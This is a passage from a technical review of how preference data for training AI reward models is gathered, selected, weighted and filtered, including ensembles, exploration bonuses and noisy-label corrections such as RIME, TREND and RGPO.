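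In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured such a shift. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to make five versions, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, as ratings of the warm versions fell and ratings of the cold ones rose.

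Familiarity therefore weakened the initial preference, whereas amplification requires the preference to grow. Feedback from experienced users could help correct a reward model that had learned too much from first impressions, but developers who rely on short trials would miss it. The warmest version was also less appealing than moderately warm ones, which suggests a limit to how much warmth users would reward.

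Other measures rose, including participants' sadness when their conversations ended, which grew by about 1.9 points a week on average and somewhat faster with the warm versions. Most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. If people return to a chatbot out of attachment even as they enjoy it less, a reward based on daily use could favour warmth long after ratings stop doing so. Kirk and colleagues didn't retrain any model on the participants' responses, so the experiment covers only the model's effect on users.

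In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) model the whole loop. An AI model learns from its users' beliefs, and the users learn from the model without realising that its answers partly repeat their own views. They therefore count the same evidence twice. With N − 1 users, the group becomes certain of a false answer if

(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂ > 1

where λ₁ is the weight the model gives to each user's belief and λ₂ is the weight each user gives to the model's. With 100 users and weights of 0.1, the product is exactly 1, so each cycle returns as much old evidence as went in. Above 1, the recycled evidence grows exponentially and overwhelms new observations. Accidents in the earliest evidence then decide what everyone believes.

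This is genuine amplification, but the condition is harder to meet than it looks. The model in these equations adds up its users' evidence. If it averaged their beliefs instead, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the condition would become λ₂ > 1, which means users would have to trust the model more than their own observations. This threshold resembles the earlier one for evaluators who adopt the reward model's preferences, where errors grow only if c is above 1.

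Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of the loop in WildChat, a year-long record of conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They measured the diversity of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. The trend in diversity turned downwards at all three model updates they could examine, though one result was ambiguous under other measures of diversity. Over the whole period, diversity fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. When they followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for other influences, all six estimates of the updates' effect were negative, but only two were statistically significant.

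The researchers call this early evidence and say they aren't certain what caused the drops. WildChat also records what people wrote about, not which responses they preferred, so even if the updates did narrow users' interests, the data can't be used to tell whether the labels for the next reward model became more biased as a result.

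## Choosing comparisons that can expose a wrong reward model

Developers can counter the loss of mixed pairs by having the policy generate more responses than evaluators will judge, then choosing which two to compare. In the two-style example, the policy came to use style A 97% of the time. If it generates sixteen responses to each prompt, there is a 41% chance that at least one uses style B. Twenty labels could then cover about eight mixed pairs instead of 1.3.

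Pair selection can only use responses that the policy writes. With β = 0.1, getting a single mixed pair still takes about 15 rounds when choosing from sixteen responses, down from about 120.

Developers don't know in advance which feature the reward model has misjudged, so they need a general rule for choosing pairs. Most systems compare two random responses from the policy, which *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) calls passive exploration. Developers can instead compare the response they expect to be best with the one they expect to be worst, or choose pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees.

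### Disagreement and toss-ups

Suppose ten reward models each predict the probability that an evaluator will prefer the first of two answers. For one pair of answers, all ten predict 0.5. For another, five predict 0.1 and five predict 0.9. The average prediction is 0.5 for both pairs, but the variance is 0 for the first pair and 0.4², or 0.16, for the second. A single reward model that predicted 0.5 for both pairs wouldn't show this difference.

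All ten models give each answer in the first pair a 50% chance of winning, so the label provides no evidence about which model is right. On the second pair, five models give the first answer a 90% chance of winning and five give it 10%, so at least five must be wrong. If the first answer wins, that result was nine times as likely under the models that predicted 90% as under those that predicted 10%, so a single label is strong evidence for one group over the other.

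*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) turned this idea into a rule that selects the question on which plausible models disagree most. The rule calculates the expected information in a label as the uncertainty of the models' average prediction minus the average uncertainty of their individual predictions. This gives 1 − 1 = 0 bits for the toss-up and 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits for the disputed pair. *BALD-SAM* (2026), which applies the rule to marking objects in images, warns that methods based on predictive uncertainty alone can fail to distinguish what a model hasn't learned from ambiguity that no label will resolve. In preference learning, a method with this flaw would use its labels on pairs that people find equally good.

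Inconsistent evaluators make even a well-chosen question less informative. If 20% of labels flip at random, predictions of 10% and 90% for a careful reader's choice become 26% and 74% for the recorded label. The expected information per label then falls by about two-thirds, from 0.53 to 0.17 bits.

### Sixteen responses and a hundred reward models

Asghari and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, built this kind of selection into continual collection. Their policy was a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. Each cycle has five steps:

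1. The policy writes sixteen responses to each of 64 prompts, which gives 120 possible pairs per prompt.
2. An ensemble of 100 reward models predicts the evaluator's choice for each pair.
3. The system sends the evaluator the pair with the greatest variance in those predictions, one pair per prompt.
4. The 64 new labels update the main reward model and then each member of the ensemble.
5. The main reward model's predictions update the policy, using both the labelled pairs and pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses.

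The fifth step also uses a second batch of 64 prompts that evaluators never see. The system chooses uncertain pairs to train the reward model and adds pairs of the best and worst responses to train the policy.

Training a hundred separate reward models of this size would take a great deal of compute, so the ensemble members here are small networks that share the main reward model's body. Together they add well under 5% to its parameters. Each member sums the outputs of a trainable network and a fixed random network. The random networks should help where ordinary ensembles fail, when lists have won all three of their mixed pairs and every member has learned from the same three wins. Members that started with different scores for lists can still disagree about how much better lists are. But all members use the same body, so they can't disagree about a distinction that it doesn't represent.

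One example asks whether a comment about water in food is positive or negative. The pair of responses with the least variance across the ensemble was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral." The example used the ensemble's initial parameters, before it had learned from any labels. The disagreement therefore came from the random networks' sensitivity to differences in meaning, not from anything the ensemble had learned about evaluators.

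### The collapse of earlier online methods

Earlier methods that updated the policy continually tended to improve for a while and then collapse. Asghari and colleagues could avoid this by lowering the learning rate or returning to an earlier version of the policy, but both reduced performance. They found a better solution in a small change to the signal that tells the policy how strongly to reinforce a response Y when comparing it with Y′:

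P(Y preferred to Y′) − ½ + ε

They call the small positive number ε an affirmative nudge. Suppose the reward model gives Y a 60% chance of winning. Without the nudge, training pushes Y up and Y′ down, each with a strength of 0.10. If ε is 0.02 (an invented value), the pushes become 0.12 up and 0.08 down.

Asghari and colleagues don't explain why this works, but research on related training methods suggests a reason. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) found that policies trained repeatedly on responses from an older version collapsed after training had made low-scoring responses too unlikely. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) describes a similar remedy, AsymRE, which lowers the baseline that rewards are measured against to give good responses more weight. Asghari and colleagues' policy learned from fresh responses, so the cause may be different.

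The nudge prevented the collapse without changing how evaluators labelled responses or how the reward model learned from the labels. So mistaken labels can't have been the whole cause, even though the collapse looks like compounding error.

### What the tenfold gain measures

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the full method matched a policy trained offline on 200,000. Choosing uncertain pairs accounts for only part of this gain. Continual updating with randomly chosen pairs also did much better than offline training, and the offline version didn't use the nudge.

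The paper's thousandfold gain in label efficiency is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to each method's win rate and projected that a million labels would achieve the same win rate as a billion collected offline. Their experiments had 200,000 training prompts with one label each, so the offline curve extends to about 5,000 times as many labels as they used. The formula also assumes that the win rate over the starting policy keeps rising towards 100%.

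All the labels came from a simulator, a larger reward model trained on real human choices. It drew each label at random according to the pair's Bradley-Terry probability, so the labels were noisy but unbiased. The same simulator then measured the win rates. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a system can learn an evaluator's preferences from far fewer noisy labels, but it doesn't test whether those preferences are mistaken.

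### Pairs for the reward model and pairs for the policy

Results from other experiments differ on which pairs are best. Dwaracherla and colleagues kept the policy fixed, chose pairs from 100 candidate responses and used the resulting reward model for best-of-N sampling. Choosing the pair with the most variance did worse than double Thompson sampling, which picks two ensemble members at random and compares the response each scores highest. They point out that choosing by variance alone can waste labels on responses already known to be poor. Double Thompson sampling compares responses that each have some chance of being the best.

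Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found almost the opposite in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. They gathered responses from 30 language models, used various rules to select one pair per prompt, and had another language model label the pairs. They then trained a reward model and, separately, a DPO policy on the pairs each rule selected. The table shows the improvement over the starting model on benchmarks scored from 0 to 1.

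| Pairs chosen for labelling | Policy's average gain | Reward model's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Greatest uncertainty | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Best against worst | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| Largest plausible gap | 0.120 | 0.339 |

Uncertain pairs beat random ones by 0.019 for the reward model, just below the 0.02 that the researchers treat as meaningful, but were clearly worse for the policy. DPO learns directly from the selected pairs, and Melikidze and colleagues suggest that two similarly good responses give it a weak, noisy signal. Dwaracherla and colleagues used their pairs only to train a reward model, which may explain why double Thompson sampling worked better for them.

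Best-against-worst selection requires the labelling model to assess all 30 responses to find the two extremes. The last rule in the table avoids this work by using an ensemble's estimates to find a pair in which one response could be much better than the other. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen this way beat policies trained on 60,000 random pairs.

Pairs with a large predicted gap can also expose mistakes that uncertain pairs don't. If every ensemble member confidently overrates lists, they will all agree when comparing a list with a plain answer, so variance-based selection will skip that pair. A rule that compares the highest- and lowest-scoring responses would choose such a pair, and evaluators with no preference for lists would often contradict the prediction. But if the plain answer is also worse in other ways, evaluators will prefer the list for those reasons and the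 mistake will go unnoticed.

Some tests show little benefit from choosing pairs actively rather than at random. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, compared random and active selection in online DPO with models of up to 7 billion parameters. Active selection didn't consistently improve win rates, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. They suggest that responses sampled at random from the current policy are already informative enough. However, they tested only one selection method, which chose the prompts where the policy's responses were most uncertain and then the pairs with the largest gap in implied score. The method used no ensemble, so it didn't separate uncertainty caused by too little data from uncertainty caused by closely matched responses.

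Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, estimated uncertainty from the last layer of a single small reward model. They compared a promising response with another strong one, with the one whose chance of winning was most uncertain, or with one chosen by a mixture of the two rules. With 1,400 labels, these methods reached 57.7% to 59.7% accuracy, compared with 56.1% for random pairs. In a single run with 3,500 labels, always choosing a strong rival worked best, at 63.5%, while the most uncertain rival gave 58.7% and random pairs 54.9%. Cercola and colleagues think exploration matters less once the reward model has enough data. They also note that Christiano and colleagues (2017) found that choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement made performance worse on some tasks.

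### Bonuses for uncertain responses

Unlike choosing among candidates, an exploration bonus changes which responses the policy tends to generate. It adds to the reward of responses whose quality is uncertain, so the policy generates more of them. This is called optimism because the policy acts as if uncertain responses were about as good as the evidence allows.

In the two-style example, A leads by seven wins to three, an estimated score gap of 0.85 with a standard error of 0.69. If the developers add a bonus of one standard error to the score of B, the style that the policy has nearly abandoned, A's lead shrinks to 0.16. With β = 0.25, the policy then uses A 65% of the time instead of 97%, and about nine of the next 20 random pairs contain one response in each style. As labels for those pairs arrive, the standard error falls, and so does the bonus.

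*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) describes a full cycle of this kind. The evaluator compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy, and the developers refit the reward model to all the comparisons so far. They then add the bonus and calculate the best policy for the resulting optimistic rewards.

Researchers judge such methods by their regret, the total reward lost over T rounds compared with always using the best policy. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Xie and colleagues' result, described earlier, shows that a bonus might be needed because online DPO without one can take exponentially long to find a response that the reference policy rarely produces. But Wu and colleagues proved that a method without a bonus can also succeed, and they note that bonuses are often difficult to implement.

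### How bonuses go wrong

A bonus that encourages the right responses can still produce the wrong comparisons. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gives an example with three responses, one worth 1 and two worth 0. The policy initially chooses each with equal probability, so there is a 4/9 chance that the first comparison leaves out the best response. When that happens, evaluators haven't yet compared either poor response with the best one. Both then get a large bonus, because the bonus measures how uncertain each response's value is relative to the best.

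The policy then almost always writes one of the two poor responses. Evaluators keep comparing these with each other, which gives no information about how either compares with the best response. If rewards can't exceed 1 and β is 0.1, the policy writes the best response only about once in 22,000 tries. There is at least a 16% chance that the policy remains clearly worse than the best policy for about 11,000 comparisons.

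Li and Yan show that drawing one of the two responses from the fixed reference policy, an obvious fix, can also fail. If the reference policy produces mostly poor responses, the new policy's response wins nearly every comparison, and the labels don't show which of two good responses is better.

Their solution is to compare responses from the current and previous policies and to measure uncertainty relative to the latest policy, so that the standard of comparison improves during training. They prove that regret then grows roughly in proportion to

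T^((β+1)/(β+2))

With β = 0.1, the exponent is 0.52, so running a hundred times as many rounds reduces the bound on the average loss by a factor of about nine. Earlier bonus methods had a slightly better exponent of 0.5, but their bounds also contained a factor that grows exponentially as β shrinks. Li and Yan's proof covers a single prompt with a limited set of responses.

A bonus can also have no effect. Several methods train the reward model with a bonus for giving high scores to whatever the best policy would write. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* proves that under a KL penalty, one common form of this bonus leads to the same policies as no bonus. Raising every score by the same amount earns the bonus but changes neither the reward model's predictions nor the policy. With some other penalties, the bonus favours responses that the reference policy already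 writes often, the opposite of what exploration requires. The paper proposes adjusting the bonus according to the reference policy's probabilities so that it favours rare responses.

### Bonuses that count past comparisons

Early labels can distort the exploration bonus as well as the reward model. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that many bonuses depend on averages over the current policy's responses, which are hard to estimate from a few past comparisons. After a little bad feedback, the policy may stop producing a promising kind of response, and the mistake can go uncorrected for many rounds.

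Their method, DEPO, bases the bonus on which differences evaluators have already compared:

b = γ · √(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ), where V = λI + Σ ψₛψₛᵀ

Here ψ is a list of numbers describing how two responses differ, taken from the language model's internal activity. V combines the differences from all past comparisons, λ is a small constant that keeps the formula defined at the start, and γ sets the size of the bonus. If responses differed only in whether they used a list, the bonus would be γ/√(λ + n) after n comparisons of a response with a list to one without. With λ = 1, the bonus would halve after three such comparisons and fall to a tenth of its initial value after 99.

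This bonus doesn't depend on which response won, so an unlucky streak of losses shrinks it no faster than the same number of mixed wins and losses would. But the streak still lowers the estimated reward, possibly by more than the bonus adds. To save computation, the practical version applies the bonus to responses already in the dataset. It can therefore discourage the policy from abandoning those responses, but it doesn't directly reward kinds of responses the policy has never generated.

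In the theoretical version, regret grows as √T, and the bound is smaller when the comparisons cover many kinds of difference. The bound still contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards, and the proof assumes that reward is a weighted sum of known features.

DEPO's measured gains were modest. After three rounds with an 8-billion-parameter model, its win rate was 74.1% on prompts like those used in training, compared with 72.5% for online DPO without a bonus and 73.2% for the best earlier bonus method. DEPO's comparisons also covered a somewhat wider range of differences. Doubling the weight of the bonus lowered the win rate to 72.4%, erasing the gain. The improvement was larger on programming problems, where the labels came from testing the code. DEPO solved 18.8% of the medium-difficulty problems, compared with 14.5% for online DPO.

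### Learning a shared bias faster

All these methods help a reward model learn what evaluators will choose, including any bias the evaluators share. Detecting the evaluators' unjustified 55% lean towards style A takes about 400 pairs in which only one response uses A. If the policy uses A 97% of the time, random selection needs about 6,300 labels to include that many such pairs, but choosing each pair from sixteen candidates could need only about 1,000. The reward model would then become confident in the mistaken preference after about a sixth as many labels.

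Once the reward model has learned the evaluators' biases, nothing in the method prompts a correction. Every ensemble member predicts that A wins 55% of the time, so the variance between their predictions falls to nearly zero and the system requests labels for other questions. An exploration bonus shrinks for the same reason. The regret guarantees don't protect against this error, because they define the true reward as whatever explains the evaluators' choices. Melikidze and colleagues acknowledge that their method may amplify annotators' or judges' biases.

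Oh and colleagues found that when a weak reward model supplied the preferences, some policies won over 90% of comparisons scored by that model while their accuracy on general benchmarks fell by more than ten percentage points. Active selection prevented such collapses in Gemma-2B, one of the smaller models, for which random selection lowered accuracy by 12 points on average, with very large differences between runs. Active selection made much less difference with the other models.

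## Weighting and filtering inconsistent labels during training

Choosing comparisons well doesn't make evaluators' answers more reliable. While the rounds continue, developers can also correct for an expected share of labeling errors or reduce the influence of labels and evaluators that look unreliable. These remedies address the first two premises of the compounding claim, that evaluators' errors don't average out and that the reward model fits some of them early.

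### Repeating comparisons

Showing evaluators some comparisons twice, as Liu and colleagues propose, gives developers a running measure of carelessness. In their model, the chance that an evaluator gives the same label both times is

½ + η(1 − δ)/2

where η is the share of comparisons the evaluator reads carefully and δ measures how unsettled their preferences are even then. With settled preferences, someone who is careful 95% of the time repeats 97.5% of labels, and someone who is careful 80% of the time repeats 90%. But an evaluator who is always careful and has a δ of 0.2 also repeats 90%, so the check can't separate carelessness from indecision.

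Checking labels against an expert's is harder still. On three of the four datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, an expert would need to inspect roughly 100 to 500 labels per evaluator to identify careless evaluators reliably, because so many of the comparisons are close.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes several ways to use consistency checks in training. Developers can exclude inconsistent evaluators, give their labels less weight, or treat the reward as more uncertain where labels are inconsistent. Excluding evaluators may remove valid information along with the noise.

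### Correcting for a known flip rate

If developers know how often labels flip at random, they can correct for the flips without finding out which labels are wrong. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, replace the usual loss on each comparison with

[(1 − ε) × loss on the label − ε × loss on the reversed label] / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose ε is 0.2 and the model gives the better answer a 60% chance of winning. The corrected loss is 0.38 if the label is right and 1.05 if it is wrong. Over four right labels and one wrong one, the average is 0.51, which equals the loss on a clean label. In the earlier example, where random flips turned an 80% preference into 68% of labels, the correction raises the score gap from 0.75 back to 1.39. Label smoothing, a form of the soft labels described earlier, adds the two losses instead of subtracting one from the other, and would shrink the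 gap further, to 0.44.

In tests on film reviews and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, the corrected loss was more robust to added label flips than ordinary DPO or label smoothing. Chowdhury and colleagues assume in their proofs that the flip rate is known, but in practice they choose it by cross-validation, trying several values on held-back data.

With few comparisons, though, the correction can make early overfitting worse. Under the ordinary loss, the best-fitting gap becomes infinite only if a feature wins all its mixed pairs. Under the corrected loss with ε = 0.2, the gap becomes infinite if the feature wins more than 80% of them, such as 17 out of 20.

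A single flip rate also fits poorly when evaluators err mostly on close pairs. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) therefore lets the rate vary across comparisons. The accuracy of the estimates then depends on how well the model predicts where flips occur.

### How a filter can confirm its own mistakes

Filtering goes further and discards individual labels that look wrong. Reward models learn general preferences before they memorise exceptions, so wrong labels often have a high loss early in training.

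Filtering out high-loss labels can remove correct ones, because a correct label also has a high loss when the model is wrong. If the reward model gives a preference a 97% probability, a label that agrees has a loss of 0.03, and one that disagrees has a loss of −ln 0.03, or about 3.5, so the second looks like an error. If the model became confident because of a chance run of similar labels in the first round, the filter discards the labels that would have corrected it.

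Filtering can make even a modest early error permanent. In the two-style example, style A wins seven of ten mixed pairs by chance, so the reward model gives it a 70% chance of winning the next one. Suppose a filter discards every label with a loss above 1. A win for B has a loss of 1.20, so the filter removes B's three wins, leaving A with seven wins out of seven. When the model is refitted, the best-fitting reward gap jumps from 0.85 to infinity. New mixed pairs don't correct the error, because the filter keeps only those that A wins.

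Here the reward model's error grows even though the evaluators are unbiased and there are many mixed pairs. In the earlier cases, error grew this way only when evaluators' choices followed the reward model. A filter can have the same effect by keeping mostly the labels that match the model's predictions. It can also exaggerate a real preference by removing the labels that go against it. If evaluators choose A 70% of the time, the reward model needs B's wins to learn that the preference is moderate.

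Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, analyze this dependence on the starting point more formally. Their method gives each comparison a weight between 0 and 1, where 1 means trusting the label, ½ means ignoring it and 0 means reversing it. Without the method's penalty for distrusting labels, a model with every preference backwards could fit the data equally well by treating every label as reversed. The method starts from an ordinary DPO fit, and the proof that it finds the flipped labels assumes that this first fit already points in the right direction.

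There is a proven limit on how reliably a single label can show whether it was flipped. Suppose flipped and unflipped labels are equally common and the true scores are known. If careful readers would split 70 to 30 between two responses, even the best possible test is wrong 30% of the time about whether the label was flipped. If they would split 97 to 3, it is wrong 3% of the time.

The approach can work well when the first fit is mostly right. In language-model tests with 10% to 30% of labels flipped, the policy's win rate didn't fall as the flip rate rose, and it was higher than that of ordinary DPO trained on the unflipped labels.

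Developers could test a filter by sending some of the comparisons it discards to other evaluators. If the discarded labels were random errors, most of the new labels should agree with the reward model. If the reward model is wrong, the new labels should tend to match the discarded ones. The test wouldn't detect a bias that all the evaluators share.

### RIME's filter, step by step

*RIME*, a method for training simulated robots in rounds, adds label filtering to an earlier method called PEBBLE. Evaluators compare short clips of the robot's behaviour. Before each update of the reward model, RIME sorts all the labels collected so far into those to trust, those to discard for now, and those to reverse.

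The first step is a bound on the loss of a wrong label. Suppose the reward model's loss on every correct label is at most ρ. It then gives each true preference a probability of at least exp(−ρ), so a wrong label has a loss of at least

−ln(1 − exp(−ρ)) ≈ −ln ρ + ρ/2

If ρ is 0.1, wrong labels have losses of at least 2.35, far above the loss of any correct label. In practice, RIME sets ρ to the largest loss among the labels it used in the last update. Before the first update ρ is infinite, so the filter accepts the whole first batch, including any wrong labels.

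The bound separates right labels from wrong ones only if ρ is below 0.69, which requires the model to give every correct label a probability above one half. A model that has learned a mistaken preference gives correct labels on that question a lower probability, so the theorem does not protect against the self-confirming filter.

The second step makes the filter more lenient when the data are shifting. As the robot learns, new clips look unlike the old ones, and even correct labels can have high losses. RIME therefore raises the threshold by the standard deviation of the losses multiplied by a factor that falls gradually from 3 to 1. This gives new labels more chance to change the model early on.

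Third, RIME reverses any label with a loss above 3 ln 10, or about 6.9, and trains on the reversed version. A loss this high means the model gave the label a probability below one in a thousand. Reversing these labels recovers useful data if the model is right, but if it is badly wrong, correct labels that could have fixed the mistake reinforce it instead.

The last component, the warm start, comes before any labelling. The robot explores by itself, with a reward for reaching unfamiliar positions, and the reward model learns to predict that reward. This gives the filter a better starting point than random weights. The model's first predictions also don't come from a handful of noisy labels, although evaluators aren't judging novelty.

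RIME reduces this danger but doesn't eliminate it. It stores discarded labels and tests them again at every update, so a label can return if the reward model's prediction changes. But only the labels that the filter accepts can change that prediction. On a walking task, the threshold eventually settled at 0.972, at which the filter discards any label to which the model gives less than a 38% chance. On a button-pressing task, it settled at 0.711, which raises the cutoff to 49%, so the filter discards nearly every label that contradicts the model. The researchers warn that incorrect selections can accumulate, which is why they use the warm start.

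### What RIME achieved

The researchers tested RIME on six simulated control tasks, in which a program compared clips by their true reward and then flipped up to 30% of its labels at random. Averaged over five flip rates, RIME succeeded at pressing a button 85.7% of the time, compared with 50.1% for PEBBLE. It succeeded 52.0% of the time at sweeping a ball into a hole, compared with PEBBLE's 19.1%, and 42.3% of the time at hammering, compared with 26.2%. RIME also did better than PEBBLE on two of the three walking and running tasks.

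Removing parts of the method shows how much the filter depends on its starting point. These results are for a 30% flip rate:

| Version | Walking score | Button-pressing success |
|---|---|---|
| No filter or warm start | 431 | 22.0% |
| Warm start only | 483 | 25.8% |
| Filter and label reversal only | 457 | 64.7% |
| All components | 741 | 80.0% |

On the walking task, which had only 1,000 labels, the filter did little without the warm start. At a 10% flip rate, training scored 688 with the filter and 749 without it, though results varied widely between runs. On the button-pressing task, which had 20,000 labels, the filter helped even from a poor start.

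More labels did not make up for a higher flip rate in RIME. On the walking task, it scored 741 with 1,000 labels at a 30% flip rate, but only 555 with 10,000 labels at 40%. If learning simply averaged the labels, the larger dataset would contain about twice as much information. The lower score is consistent with RIME's filter discarding useful evidence, although other limits on training could also explain it.

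Five students each labelled 100 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. Their choices disagreed with an expert's reward function nearly 40% of the time, yet RIME clearly outperformed PEBBLE.

Random flips are usually the easiest errors for this kind of filter. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tested RIME on errors that depended on the clips, such as how similar they were or how forcefully the robot moved. RIME's performance fell sharply in some settings, and methods without any filter did better in most of them. When evaluators get most comparisons of one kind wrong, the reward model learns the mistake, and the few correct labels look like errors. On the walking task, however, RIME performed better with errors linked to forceful movement than with random flips.

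### TREND's three reward models and demonstrations

A reward model that chooses its own training labels can reinforce its own mistakes. *TREND* (Huang, Levy and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses three reward models that choose labels for one another. In each batch, each model selects the 60% of labels on which its loss is lowest. The second model trains on the first's selection, the third on the second's, and the first on the third's. The models start with different weights and train on the data in different orders.

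TREND also uses one to three expert demonstrations of each task. The policy first learns to imitate them, then keeps training on them alongside reinforcement learning. The demonstrations make up half of each training batch at first and a quarter later.

The tests covered three simulated robot-arm tasks (pressing a button, opening a drawer and hammering), with 20% to 40% of labels flipped at random. With 40% flipped, TREND succeeded over 80% of the time on all three tasks. On the button task at this flip rate, PEBBLE failed completely. The three reward models alone raised success to about 40%, and adding one demonstration raised it to about 90%. On the hammering task, training each model on the labels it selected worked less well than passing those labels to another model.

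When 40% of the hammering labels were flipped, about 80% of the labels TREND trained on were correct. If the models keep 60% of all labels, they discard about 70% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. Discarding a fixed share is a weakness when the reward models make the same mistake, because they can discard every label that contradicts it if those labels make up less than 40% of the total.

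The exchange helps when the three models make different mistakes. But like the members of an ensemble, they share any error in the data. If A won most of the first mixed pairs by chance, each model may pass mainly A's wins to the others.

The demonstrations offer better protection because they don't depend on the labels or on any reward model. A policy trained on demonstrations of the drawer being opened can produce clips of successful attempts, which evaluators can compare with failures. This maintains the supply of mixed pairs even if the reward model is wrong. The demonstrations help only with behaviour that they include.

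In one test, Huang, Levy and colleagues replaced the artificially flipped labels with labels from a vision-language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which mislabelled 36.4% of comparisons in the drawer task. TREND still succeeded about 90% of the time, against about 20% for a method without filtering or demonstrations. On the other two tasks, up to half the labels were wrong, and TREND also performed poorly.

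### Learning from preferred clips as a group

*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) introduces SARA, which puts all the preferred clips in one group and all the rejected clips in another, then trains a network to represent what each group has in common. The reward for new behaviour is its similarity to the preferred group. SARA doesn't judge labels one by one, but a few mislabelled clips have little effect if they don't resemble the rest.

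Rajaram and colleagues tested SARA on simulated control tasks, using fixed sets of 100 to 500 comparisons with up to 40% of the labels flipped. SARA's results were fairly stable with up to 20% flipped, but all the methods declined at 40%. Across six tasks and four flip rates, SARA scored on average 4.9 points higher than a method that dropped the labels with the highest losses. The researchers leave online learning to future work. SARA could learn to reward an irrelevant feature if most of the preferred clips in the first round happened to share it.

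### Estimating the reliability of each evaluator

Developers of language models can judge a label by whether evaluators agree on it instead of whether it matches a reward model's prediction. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of this kind, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), for datasets in which several people label each comparison.

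RGPO first estimates the preferred answer in each comparison from everyone's labels. It then estimates how often each evaluator agrees with those estimates, including how often they call a tie, and uses these rates to revise the estimated preferences. It repeats the two steps until the estimates settle. Suppose one evaluator is right 90% of the time and two others 60%. If the first chooses A and the others choose B, B wins a majority vote, but the odds are 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 to 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or four to one in favour of A.

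The method drops comparisons that it estimates to be ties and gives the rest a weight of

½ [tanh(s/λ) + 1]

where s runs from 0 for an even split between reliable evaluators to 1 for unanimity. With the default λ of 1, the weight runs only from 0.50 to 0.88, so a unanimous comparison counts less than twice as much as an evenly split one. Removing ties is a bigger change. RGPO classified 29% of comparisons in one dataset, MultiPref, as ties, compared with 12% under simple voting. In the other, HelpSteer2, the share rose from 12% to 32%.

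Huang, Zong and colleagues trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons by 227 evaluators, and on the HelpSteer2 data, which have 11,824 comparisons. They used DPO and two related methods. RGPO improved 32 of 36 benchmark results, and the other four fell by about one percentage point or less. With DPO on MultiPref, RGPO raised the larger model's win rate on difficult prompts from 43.7% to 46.6%. Removing the reliability estimates lowered the win rate to 42.5%, while removing the weights lowered it only to 45.4%, so most of the gain came from choosing better labels.

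RGPO's largest gains came with SimPO, a training method that is sensitive to noisy labels, but some of those gains only reduced losses that SimPO had caused. On HelpSteer2, SimPO alone cut the larger model's win rate on everyday prompts from 31.6% to 12.3%. Adding RGPO raised it to 25.6%, still below the rate before training.

HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its evaluators, so the researchers treated each position in the list of annotations as one person. In MultiPref, some evaluators received low reliability scores mainly because they had labelled very few comparisons. Both problems would be worse in the first round of online training, when no evaluator has provided many labels. The experiments trained each policy once on a fixed dataset, so they don't show how RGPO behaves over several rounds.

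RGPO doesn't use a reward model to choose which labels to keep, so a reward model's early mistakes can't affect that choice. But if most evaluators mistake length for quality, the evaluators who don't will look unreliable.

### Dissent as error or as a difference in values

Measuring reliability by agreement penalises evaluators with unusual tastes. If three of four evaluators want a quick answer about stale bread and the fourth wants the chemistry, the fourth gets a low reliability score. Their vote can then count for less even when they notice a factual error the others missed.

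*Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that evaluators' preferences diverged in 24% of comparisons in HelpSteer2, one of the datasets used to test RGPO. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) argues that how developers combine such conflicting labels determines which interpretations the model can learn from.

Filtering can erase a minority preference that ordinary training would partly preserve. If 80% of evaluators prefer a quick answer to a detailed one, the reward gap is 1.39. With β = 1 and a reference policy that writes both equally often, the trained policy gives the quick answer 80% of the time. If a filter removes the minority's labels, the gap becomes infinite and the policy stops giving the detailed answer, so it can't win any comparisons in later rounds. A single reward model can also nearly erase the minority preference without a filter. With β = 0.25, the policy would give the quick answer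 99.6% of the time.

Huang, Zong and colleagues reply that their estimated preference is meant as a coherent summary of conflicting labels, not as the one objectively correct answer. RGPO also drops ties, so it doesn't force a winner on many contested comparisons. But when it does choose a winner, the policy trains towards that answer even if the estimate is only meant as a summary. The minority's preference then has no influence, and it has none when RGPO drops the comparison either.

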